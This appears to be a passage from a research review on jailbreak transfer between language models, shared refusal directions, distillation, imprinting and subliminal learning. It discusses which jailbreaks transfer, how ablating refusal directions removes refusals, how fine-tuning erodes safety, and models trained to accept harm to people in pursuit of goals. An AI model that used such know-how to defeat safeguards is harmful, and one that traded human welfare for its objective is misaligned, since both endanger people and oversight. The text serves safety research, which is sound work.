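To go beyond correlation, Angell, Brinkmann and He trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B to imitate Qwen2.5 7B, and Qwen2.5 14B to imitate Gemma 2 27B. They trained each imitator on the other model's replies to ordinary requests, mixed with the imitator's own earlier refusals of harmful requests so that it would still refuse them.

Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the Gemma–Qwen pair, or from about 44 shared neighbours out of 100 to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. In all three pairs, a jailbreak's strength on the imitator also became a better predictor of its success on the imitated model. This gain was fairly small for the fixed set of jailbreaks, at least in the smaller models, and larger for jailbreaks the researchers made specifically for the imitators.

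The final abstract says that raising similarity "causally increases transfer", but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that imitation training increases transfer. Such training changes many things about a model, including the style of its replies and possibly what it is willing to answer, so similarity may be a side effect rather than the cause. Similarity also levelled off early in training while transfer kept rising, which fits the causal claim imperfectly. The paper suggests that this is because it measured similarity at only one layer, which is possible.

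In the test with fixed jailbreaks, the imitated model stayed the same, so its average score could rise only if a different set of inputs now counted as strong on the imitator. This seems to have happened in at least one case. Angell described a type of jailbreak that worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B. After imitating Llama, Qwen resisted it too. Those inputs then drop out of the strong set, which raises Llama's average even though Llama is no easier to attack.

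Qwen's weaknesses came to resemble Llama's more closely, partly because Qwen lost some of its own. This is still interesting because the Llama replies it learned from had nothing to do with harmful requests. But when a listener at the talk asked whether Qwen's new resistance came from Llama or from further training of any kind, Angell said the evidence didn't show which. One could test this by training Qwen on a third model's replies, or on Qwen's own, and measuring transfer to Llama again.

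### From a shared failure to a shared mechanism

The argument that transfer reveals a shared mechanism has roughly these steps:

1. The same input defeats refusal in models A and B.
2. In A, it does so by acting on a particular internal mechanism, such as the refusal direction.
3. In B, it acts on a mechanism that plays the same role.
4. The input would be unlikely to defeat both models unless the two mechanisms were alike.
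5. Therefore A and B probably share a mechanism.

The first premise is an observation supported by plenty of evidence. The second has some support within individual models. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery derived a vector from one class of jailbreaks and found that it could make quite different classes less effective. They suggest that different jailbreaks may exploit a common internal mechanism. The third premise requires the same kind of measurement in the second model, since a list of successful inputs doesn't show how they succeeded.

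Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Suppose that model A refuses when its estimate of harm is high, while model B refuses when a request resembles those in its safety training. An unusually worded request could jailbreak both models for different reasons, by lowering A's estimate and by resembling nothing in B's safety training.

How strongly transfer supports a shared mechanism depends on how often jailbreaks also transfer between models without one. If they transferred between 90% of pairs with a shared mechanism and 60% of pairs without one, observing transfer would multiply the odds of a shared mechanism by only 1.5. If the second figure were 5%, observing transfer would multiply the odds by 18. Nobody knows the real figures, but some dissimilar pairs show high transfer, which suggests that the second figure may not be small.

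Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove that transfer doesn't even require two models to have matching activations. Suppose a network's output is w·h, where h is the activation that an input produces. A second network stores Q⁻¹h instead, where Q is any invertible matrix, and reads it with Qᵀw. The matrices cancel:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹h) = w·h

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any adversarial input that works on one also works on the other. But adding a displacement δ directly to the activations changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging displacement for the first network, the effect on the second is as likely to be negative as positive. With 4,096 dimensions, its average size is 0.012 times the effect on the first network, which is also the average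 size of the raw cosine between random vectors.

Two such networks can share every failure and still have a low similarity score, because stretching an axis can change nearest neighbours as well as anchor cosines. If three prompts have activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is closest to the first. In a model that stores the first coordinate three times larger, the second prompt's activation is (3, 0), so the third prompt is closest to the first.

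The two networks in the proof have the same mechanism in one sense, because Q converts one into the other. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether real models that share failures have different mechanisms. But it does show that we can't infer that directions transfer between models from the fact that jailbreaks do, at least without a map between the models.

Gupta and colleagues optimised attacks on the activations of one language model and applied them unchanged to others of the same width. The attacks almost always failed, except between models whose activations were already closely aligned. A later abstract, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning the models' representations restores transfer. An activation attack that works after such an alignment is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a jailbreak prompt that works on both models, because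 the attack acts on a known part of each model.

### Other reasons for models to fail together

Jailbreaks could work on several models because the models were trained on similar data, even if the way they refuse has nothing special in common. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper on image classifiers, argues that classifiers trained on separate samples of similar data learn the same useful but fragile features, so an altered image that exploits those features fools them all. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) replies that this holds only among models with the same kind of training objective, and that attacks rarely transfer between different kinds. Nearly all large language models are first trained to predict the next token, so we should expect attacks to transfer between them under both accounts.

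Language models also make the same mistakes in areas unrelated to safety. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The paper lists overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible reasons. Shared jailbreaks may be another example of this general tendency, and shared refusal directions may likewise be no more remarkable than shared sentiment directions.

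Jailbreaks may also work on several models because the models share a gap in safety training. If every developer trains refusal mainly on plainly worded requests, every model may fail on the same unusually worded ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a similar result in human-written software, an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The programmers had similar training and made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

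Training against attacks can make models' remaining weaknesses more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers were sensitive to. The similarity was near zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between classifiers trained for robustness, even when their architectures differed. Attacks also transferred better between the robustness-trained classifiers. If language models behave the same way, similar safety training could give models shared weaknesses even if they started with different ones.

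The imitation experiment is some evidence that this explanation is incomplete, because transfer rose without any new safety examples from the imitated model. The experiment does little to explain why the models shared failures beforehand.

*Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped the failures of five models onto a grid and measured how much the maps overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Three Claude models overlapped with each other by 0.48 to 0.55, and with models from Meta and Mistral by 0.53 to 0.56. The largest overlap, 0.69, was between the Meta and Mistral models. Sharing a developer evidently didn't make the models' failures more alike here. However, models that fail in more places will overlap more even if they have nothing else in common, so we can't tell from these figures what caused the overlap.

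General instruction-following may be the hardest explanation to exclude. All chat models learn to do what a request asks, and a jailbreak may make this ability override the training to refuse. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that jailbreaks in natural language transfer far more often than those that disguise the text. The paper attributes this to shared representations, but a difference in ability would produce the same pattern, because any competent model can follow ordinary language and fewer can interpret disguised text. The judge also gives high scores only to useful replies, which a model can't write if it has misunderstood the request.

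Varying pretraining and safety training separately could help distinguish these explanations. An experimenter could take two base models from different developers and give each the same two courses of safety training, producing four chat models. If jailbreaks transfer mainly between models with the same safety training, a common gap in that training is the likely cause. If they transfer mainly between models with the same base, pretraining matters more. If they transfer about equally between all four, general instruction-following becomes a more plausible explanation, and the experimenter could check whether the jailbreaks that transfer are the ones the models understand best.

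### What overall similarity leaves out

Even if similar representations do cause transfer, the similarity score is almost no evidence about any single direction. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, one for topic and one for refusal, and the refusal number is 0 for all ordinary prompts. A copy of the model without the refusal number would have the same nearest neighbours for all 10,000 prompts, so the similarity would be 1 even though only the original has a refusal direction.

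A listener at Angell's talk raised a realistic version of this case, in which a model would represent ordinary prompts in nearly the same way before and after refusal training but respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell replied that a correlation found with ordinary prompts is more impressive because those prompts are less closely related to jailbreaks. That is a fair point about predicting transfer, but because the prompts hardly involve refusal, the score is less useful for deciding whether two models share a refusal direction.

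The score also does not measure how far apart activations are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that it compares only which neighbours an activation has. When Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for network size, image and text models still had similar neighbours but no longer had similar local distances. So two models can share most neighbours even if a steering vector differs in length or direction between them.

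To link jailbreak transfer to a refusal direction, researchers would have to measure how far each jailbreak moves the activations along that direction in both models, then restore the component the jailbreak removed and see whether refusal returns. Arditi and colleagues found that one kind of jailbreak suppresses the refusal direction. Angell doubts that this suppression explains the kinds of jailbreak that transferred best in his study, and suspects that different jailbreaks work through different mechanisms.

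## Distillation and shared post-training data

When Angell, Brinkmann and He trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's replies to ordinary requests, the weaknesses of the two models became more alike. Developers also train chat models on text that other models wrote, and on the same public datasets. Separately pretrained models may therefore have learned some of their behaviors from the same source.

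Two models can have similar weights, similar directions or similar behaviour. Models with similar weights, such as lightly fine-tuned copies of one parent, usually have similar directions and behaviour too. Similar behaviour is much weaker evidence of similar weights or directions, since two models could refuse the same requests using quite different directions. Most studies of distillation measure only behaviour.

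### How separate models come to share training text

The simplest way for model families to share post-training data is to use the same public datasets. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B the same post-training on three of these, UltraChat-200k, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The three models then complied with 0.5–2.6% of harmful requests, averaged over four tests, and with 14–19% after further training on school mathematics problems. Their refusals were therefore similar and about equally fragile, although other safety data might have had the same result.

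*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides a stronger example. Tang and Yen fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5 7B and two of IBM's Granite 4.1 8B on safety examples from one public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. The training made the models from both developers more likely to comply with harmful requests, and to a similar level. The four models complied with 7–21% of the harmful requests in HarmBench before training and 60–65% afterwards.

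A second route is text written by another developer's model, as in Tang and Yen's own methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote the scenarios they used to change the behaviour of both a Qwen and a Mistral model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of their preference examples.

Developers may also use the same judge to pick the better answer in preference training. This judge is often a model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers and compared them with scores from models that developers use as judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. If two developers used the same judge, both might train their models toward whichever of these answers it scored higher. The study didn't train any models to test this.

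Finally, a developer can distil one model, the teacher, directly into another, the student. In one version, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. DeepSeek's R1 is a well-known teacher of this kind, and a Llama distilled from a DeepSeek model appeared in Xu and Sheng's fingerprint comparison. In another version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Google has trained smaller Gemma models this way. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text itself and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token.

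### Do different models give the same answers?

If these routes matter, models from different developers should answer alike. Jiang and colleagues put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, took 50 answers from each, and used an embedding model to turn every answer into a vector. For most pairs of models, the average cosine similarity between their answers was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

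These numbers need a baseline, because any two descriptions of a phone case will have a lot in common. The original study used pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same question.

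Schaeffer and colleagues still find some excess similarity. Between 20% and 32% of their different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in the original study. But the original pairs were answers by the same model, so the excess mainly shows that models repeat themselves. Between different models, average similarity in the original study ranged from about the different-idea baseline to about 0.1 above it. This comparison is rough because the averages and the baseline come from different sets of models and questions.

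The original measurements also included how many of the 25 models were represented among the 50 most similar answers to a question. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if every model had a style entirely its own and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable, so the models in the study were still fairly distinct.

The content of the answers is better evidence of a shared habit. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 metaphors about time, written by 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. Among 2,150 answers from 43 open-weight models in the original study, the figure was 90.2%. But people have made this comparison since Heraclitus, so the models could have learned it from human text in pretraining rather than from each other. Neither study has a usable sample of human answers.

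Both studies measure how similar the models' outputs are but do not determine the cause. Researchers have to control the training to find out what passes from one model to another.

### A teacher's attitude to harm

Tang and Yen used 22 short scenarios to train two copies of Qwen3 32B, one to accept harm to people when that helped it reach a goal and the other to avoid harm. They tested both copies and the unmodified model on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between its objective and people's welfare. The harm-accepting copy avoided harm in 25% of the benchmark's scenarios, the unmodified model in 51% and the harm-avoiding copy in 56%.

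All three versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only questions that every version could answer correctly, and trained separate students on each version's correct answers. The training text contained no harmful requests and no refusals. The table shows how often the students avoided harm.

| Student | What the student learned from | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
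|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | the teacher's answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | the teacher's answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | the teacher's probabilities for the student's own answers | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | the teacher's probabilities for the student's own answers | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

Each student moved toward its teacher's attitude, a shift Tang and Yen call imprinting. The Granite result matters more here because Granite and Qwen come from different developers. On-policy distillation had a smaller effect, and in Qwen2.5 the harm-avoiding teacher had almost the same effect as the unmodified one.

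A good part of the effect came from about 2% of the tokens in the answers, those where the two altered teachers would have chosen different next words given the same preceding text. Many were ordinary words such as "rather" and "outcome". Leaving all of these tokens out of the training reduced the gap between the two altered teachers' students from 28 to 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5 and from 23 to 10 in Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. But the effect remained when another model paraphrased the answers, so it can't depend entirely on the teacher's exact wording.

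Later preference training, which used the same data for every student, raised harm avoidance but did not eliminate the earlier differences between students. The gap between students of the harm-accepting teachers and students of the unmodified teachers shrank from 17 points to 7 in Granite, but only from 15 to 13 in Qwen2.5.

The imprinting effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers, and the Granite students hardly differed from one another. The choice of Qwen teacher also had no consistent effect on whether students complied with the openly harmful requests in HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The attitude that passed between families concerned trade-offs between goals and harm, and it may have little to do with the refusal direction. The study measured only behaviour, so the students might represent this attitude along quite different directions from their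 teachers.

### Subliminal learning

Imprinting resembles subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student then tended to name the same animal as its favourite. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also showed it in Qwen2.5 7B.

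The effect worked far better when the teacher and student started as the same model. Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe it, depends on this common start. The basic idea fits in a few lines. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its preference. For any given input, the change alters the teacher's outputs by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

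η·Jᵀ(JΔ)

where η is a small positive number, the learning rate. The dot product of this step with Δ is

Δ·ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. So the student's weights can't move away from the teacher's change, and they normally move some way toward it, even if the input has nothing to do with animals.

The argument fails for a student with different starting weights. Its outputs depend on its weights through some other matrix K, so its step is η·Kᵀ times the whole difference between the two models' outputs. That step need not align with Δ, because the two models' weights don't correspond.

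*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in the activations of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's average activation, and training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a closely aligned direction. Ablating the prompt's direction in the teacher while it wrote the numbers removed nearly all of the effect.

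This suggests why training on one model's numbers rarely passes its preference to an unrelated model. Suppose that in one model, the direction for liking cats happens to make the digit 7 slightly more likely. A student that starts as a copy of this model can learn to write more 7s by moving along the cat direction. In another model, the cat direction might make the digit 3 more likely instead, so training it to write more 7s would not make it like cats more. Blank and colleagues' test fits this explanation. Steering Qwen2.5 or OLMo 3 along a preference direction most reliably improved its predictions of text that the same model had written with that preference, and steering OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

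Later experiments show that a common start isn't strictly necessary:

- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B wrote a million number sequences while prompted to love cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and a Llama 3.1 8B student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. This improved letter counting in a student built on the same Qwen model. A student built on Nemotron, from another family, scored 9.5%, which is practically the same as its control's 9.3%.
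- Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families on numbers. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did so, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Both medians leave out the students that didn't beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect.

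The training method may also affect transfer. Blank and colleagues saw preferences transfer only when they trained small added matrices and kept the original weights fixed, but Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

Subliminal learning through numbers is therefore a poor explanation for directions that recur in different families. It works best between models that start from the same weights, and those models share their directions anyway. Results with the Granite students suggest that traits transfer between families more easily through ordinary language. This makes sense because a sentence has roughly the same meaning for every model, while a link between cats and the digit 7 is specific to one model's weights.

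### Carrying safety to another family

Shang and colleagues tried to transfer as much safety as possible from their teacher, SafeLM 1.7B, whereas the imprinting experiments deliberately kept safety out of the training text. SafeLM's developers had put refusals, rewritten web pages and moral lessons into its pretraining data. Models pretrained this way retain their refusals unusually well during later fine-tuning.

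In this experiment, students continued texts from SafeLM's safety data and were corrected using the teacher's probabilities. They also received the ordinary safety post-training described earlier. Llama and SafeLM split text into different tokens, so the researchers first matched the stretches of text that both models' tokens covered. The table shows the average share of harmful requests the students complied with, before and after fine-tuning on mathematics.

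| Student | Safety post-training only | With SafeLM as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.6% → 14.2% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6% → 18.7% | 1.7% → 11.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% → 16.7% | 0.4% → 11.9% |

After the same post-training, SafeLM went from 0.2% to 0.8%. The students gained only part of its robustness, and the two Llamas ended up much further from that level than SmolLM2, SafeLM's ordinary counterpart. The benefit was also uneven, since on JailbreakBench the larger Llama complied slightly more often with SafeLM as its teacher than without it (18% against 15%).

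Part of the improvement could come from extra training on safety texts, regardless of the teacher. For SmolLM2, the researchers tested this with a teacher that had only ordinary safety post-training. Compliance after fine-tuning was 15.8%, no better than with post-training alone. They didn't repeat this control for the Llamas. A cruder way of matching tokens left the smaller Llama's compliance at 23.6%, so the safety texts can't have been enough by themselves, but a badly matched teacher might also do some harm.

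This is reasonable evidence that safety behaviour can be deliberately transferred from one model family to another. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether refusal in the Llama models depends on a direction similar to SafeLM's refusal direction.

### What distillation does to the refusal direction

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) compared the refusal directions of smaller chat models before and after distillation from larger chat models in the same family. The students trained on about 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, learning partly from the reference answers and partly from the teacher's probabilities. The training text had the usual chat markers in one condition and was plain in the other. All the results in the table come from prompts with chat markers.

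| Student | Training text | Cosine with its earlier refusal direction | Compliance on SORRY-Bench | Compliance on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | chat markers | 0.53 | 16% → 51% | 12% → 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | plain | 0.99 | 16% → 19% | 12% → 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | chat markers | 0.75 | 27% → 31% | 12% → 40% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | plain | 0.97 | 27% → 27% | 12% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | chat markers | 0.54 | 36% → 41% | 18% → 31% |
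| Qwen2.5 3B | plain | 0.99 | 36% → 35% | 18% → 18% |

After training on harmless data with chat markers, the students' refusal direction changed substantially, and they also became less likely to refuse. But behaviour can change even when the direction barely moves. When the data was plain text, Llama's refusal direction stayed almost the same, while its compliance on HarmBench rose from 12% to 30%.

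Training on plain text may protect refusals less than the table suggests. It could simply have changed how the students handle prompts without chat markers, which the table doesn't cover. When Budathoki and colleagues ran SORRY-Bench with such prompts, compliance in the students trained on plain text rose by 13 to 21 percentage points.

The teacher may also contribute less to these changes than the word "distillation" implies. The researchers trained other students without a teacher, using only the reference answers with chat markers. Gemma's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose to 53%, and Qwen's on HarmBench rose to 32%, both slightly above the figures for distillation. But on HarmBench, Llama and Gemma complied more often when trained with a teacher than without one (40% against 23% for Llama, and 20% against 13% for Gemma).

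The study also compares each student only with the same model before distillation, not with its teacher. Gemma's refusal direction moved (cosine 0.53), but this comparison doesn't show whether it moved toward the teacher's. Researchers could test this with Kim and Han's anchor coordinates, which work for models of different widths. They would measure how similar the student's and teacher's refusal directions are before and after distillation, using a student trained only on the reference answers as the control. If the similarity rose more in the distilled student than in the control, distillation would be passing on the direction as well as the behaviour. Pairing a Qwen teacher with a Granite student would show whether this can happen between families.

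## Why the same directions appear in separately trained models

Distillation can pass an attitude from a Qwen model to a Granite model, but it can't explain every shared direction. GPT-2 and Pythia both have sentiment directions, and they are base models from different developers with no chat model as a teacher. There are three broader explanations:

- **Common pretraining data.** Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, so their models learn the same associations from the same pages.
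- **Similar post-training.** Developers train chat models to refuse much the same requests in much the same tone, often on the same public datasets.
- **Convergence.** Some structure helps to predict almost any text about the world, so every good predictor ends up with it, whichever pages it was trained on.

More than one of these could be true, and the answer could differ between concepts. The table shows what each explanation predicts by itself.

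| | Common pretraining data | Similar post-training | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | They share directions if they trained on similar text. | They lack the directions or don't act on them. | They share directions if they predict text well. |
| Models with different data | They differ more the less their pretraining text overlaps. | They differ only if their post-training does. | They still share directions. |
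| Larger models | They are more alike only if they also share more text. | Size makes no particular difference. | They are more alike because they predict better. |
| Untrained models | They share nothing. | They share nothing. | They share nothing. |

The last row can't distinguish between the three explanations. Untrained models are still a useful control, because agreement between them would have to come from the architecture or the measurement method.

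### Truth directions before and after post-training

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two models built on it, Meta's own chat version and Tulu 3 SFT, which other researchers made by fine-tuning the base model on a public set of example answers. The study treats Tulu as a stage between the base and chat models, but Meta didn't build its chat model on Tulu. All three models have the same axes because the two fine-tuned models inherited them from the base, so raw cosines between directions from different models are meaningful.

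The truth directions of the three models had high cosine similarity. On six topics, a probe from the base model was about as accurate in the chat model as the chat model's own probe, with differences ranging from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points. In Mistral 7B, they ranged from −0.2 to +4.7 points.

Steering gave the same result. Du and colleagues shifted activations to make the model call false statements true and true ones false, then divided each change by the largest change possible. In Llama's chat model, the base model's direction produced 0.78 of the maximum change on average, and the chat model's own direction produced 0.76. In Mistral's chat model, the two scores differed by at most 0.02 on every topic. Post-training therefore can't be the source of the truth direction in these two families.

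### Does a base model have a refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four base models and compared the activations with the refusal directions of the corresponding chat models. As in the chat models, cosine similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They conclude that safety training repurposes a direction that already exists in the base model.

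Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each base model and tried to use it in the models built on that base. In the Llama family, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the other two directions, and they concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

| Model | Harmless requests: unmodified | Own direction added | Base direction added | Harmful requests: unmodified | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated |
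|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1 | 59 | — | 21 | 17 | — |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 SFT | 1 | 100 | 85 | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0 | 100 | 8 | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B, chat | 3 | 68 | 27 | 85 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 2 | 75 | 9 | 98 | 0 | 87 |

A model can express a direction without using it to refuse, which resolves most of the apparent conflict. Arditi and colleagues read the base models' activations but didn't intervene on them. Distinguishing a question about bombs from one about bread helps a base model predict text, because different text tends to follow each. It can do this without refusing either, and the Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests.

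Adding the base model's own direction raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%. Du and colleagues also cite Kissane and colleagues, who found that adding a chat model's refusal direction to the base model makes it refuse. So the later steps that produce a refusal seem to exist before post-training, but harmful requests don't usually trigger them. If so, post-training would mainly strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing.

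The low cosine is a separate puzzle. Let b be the base model's own difference in means and r̂ the chat model's refusal direction. If we measure both at the same layer and token, the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along r̂ in the base model is

b·r̂ = ‖b‖ cos(b, r̂)

The base model therefore separates the prompts along r̂, on average, only if the cosine is above zero, but a fairly small cosine may be enough. If b has length 5 and the cosine is 0.2, the averages are 1 apart, which is a clear separation if the activations within each group vary by only about 0.2 along r̂.

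The two studies also took their measurements at different places. Arditi and colleagues read both versions of a model at a newline right after the instruction. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token for each version separately. For Llama, they used the fourth-to-last token in the base model and the last token in the chat model. Different tokens can hold different information, as the commas in the sentiment experiments showed. This difference in measurement probably isn't the whole explanation, because both Gemma directions came from the same layer and token, and the base direction still had little effect on the chat model.

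The results in the table are also less uniform than the study's conclusion. In Qwen, ablating the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as ablating the chat model's own direction did. Du and colleagues count this as a failed transfer, but it looks more like a success. However, the refusal tests did not use random directions as controls, so the ablation may have reduced refusals by generally disrupting a very small model. In Tulu, even ablating the model's own direction left 79% of refusals in place, so the base direction's failure there is weak evidence against transfer. The tests that added a base vector are harder to interpret, because the vector could point the right way but be too short to have an effect.

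The most informative comparison may be between Tulu and Meta's chat model, which were post-trained differently from the same base model. Adding Tulu's direction to Meta's chat model made it refuse 98% of harmless requests, and ablating that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36%. The base model's direction had almost no effect in the same tests. Two different courses of post-training therefore produced refusal directions with similar effects, which supports the second explanation. But the base model's representation of harm may have led both to similar directions.

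Pretraining thus seems to teach models to recognise harm, while post-training provides most of the control over whether they refuse. The persona results fit this fairly well, since the Assistant Axis also had some effect in base models.

### Putting safety training into pretraining

Another test is to change pretraining and see what happens to refusal. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For one model, they inserted a safety judgement after about every hundred words. A small classifier wrote the judgements, which were either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. The comparison model trained on the same text without the judgements. They then post-trained both models on Tulu 3 data, which includes examples of refusals.

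Pretraining, as well as post-training, apparently affects how robust refusal is. Both models complied with almost no plainly worded harmful requests, but the model with the inserted judgements held up better against attacks that optimise the prompt, attacks that begin the model's answer for it, and further fine-tuning.

This doesn't show that pretraining changed the refusal direction, because Li and colleagues also put safety judgements into the first model's post-training data. That model writes judgements as it answers and can stop when it writes "Unsafe", so the written judgements could account for much of the protection. It would help to compute refusal directions in both models before post-training, and again after giving both identical post-training.

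A smaller experiment in the same study is relevant to the role of shared training data. The researchers trained models with 135 million parameters on text about invented drugs and their effects. They treated statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" as acceptable, since a patient may need to know about side effects, but treated answers to "what can cause heart failure?" as harmful.

Removing every harmful statement from the training text didn't remove the model's ability to answer harmful questions. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, the model gave the harmful answer 30.6% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning the figure was 43.2%. The model had evidently learned to reverse statements from the safe examples. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%.

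A model can acquire an ability without seeing direct examples of it, as long as the remaining text contains the information it needs. If the same is true of concepts, two models could develop the same direction from quite different text. The experiment behind this measured answers rather than directions, so it is only suggestive evidence about directions.

### How much do unrelated models share?

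If separately trained models converge, they should share many concepts unrelated to safety. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, using 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families and 25 image models. For each pair of models, they reduced the activations to the same number of dimensions and rescaled every axis to the same spread. They then fitted one rotation, with reflections allowed, and tested it on other examples.

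They measured agreement in two ways. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two models' activations for concept i after this alignment, the scores are

pointwise: cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)

displacement: cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

The second score measures whether the displacement from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", points the same way in both models. Between language models, the average was 0.91 for displacements and 0.36 for individual concepts.

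Much of this gap may come from each model's average activation, which the study adds back before computing both scores. The average is the same for both concepts, so it cancels in the displacement between them, but it stays in the pointwise score. Suppose two models represent "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (−1, 0), but the first adds (0, 2) to everything and the second adds (0, −2). "Dog" is then at (1, 2) in one model and (1, −2) in the other, so the pointwise score is −0.6. The displacement from "cat" to "dog" is (2, 0) in both models, so the displacement score is 1.

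Displacement is the right score for safety-relevant directions because a difference in means is also a displacement, between two averages, and a constant shift cancels in both. The displacement score of 0.91 is therefore evidence that unrelated models share directions of the same general kind as a refusal vector.

The rescaling gives every axis the same spread, which removes the sort of stretching that may have made Gemma look unusual in Kim and Han's anchor coordinates. The 0.91 is an average over pairs that include Gemma models, so stretching now looks like a somewhat more likely explanation. But the rescaling also makes the alignment more flexible than a rotation of the original activations.

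Shang and colleagues used untrained networks as a control. When they compared displacements between individual photo captions instead of concepts, trained language models scored 0.73 and untrained networks scored close to zero. Architecture and the fitting procedure therefore don't produce the agreement by themselves.

Simple word statistics don't seem to explain why the directions recur either. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 base models from six families. They placed about 300 words in sentences such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving" followed by the word, and compared the pattern of similarities between words in each pair of models. On a scale from 0 to 1, most pairs scored above 0.7 at matching depths. The agreement was much lower when the researchers shuffled words between the sentence templates,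 and when they compared the models with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words around it.

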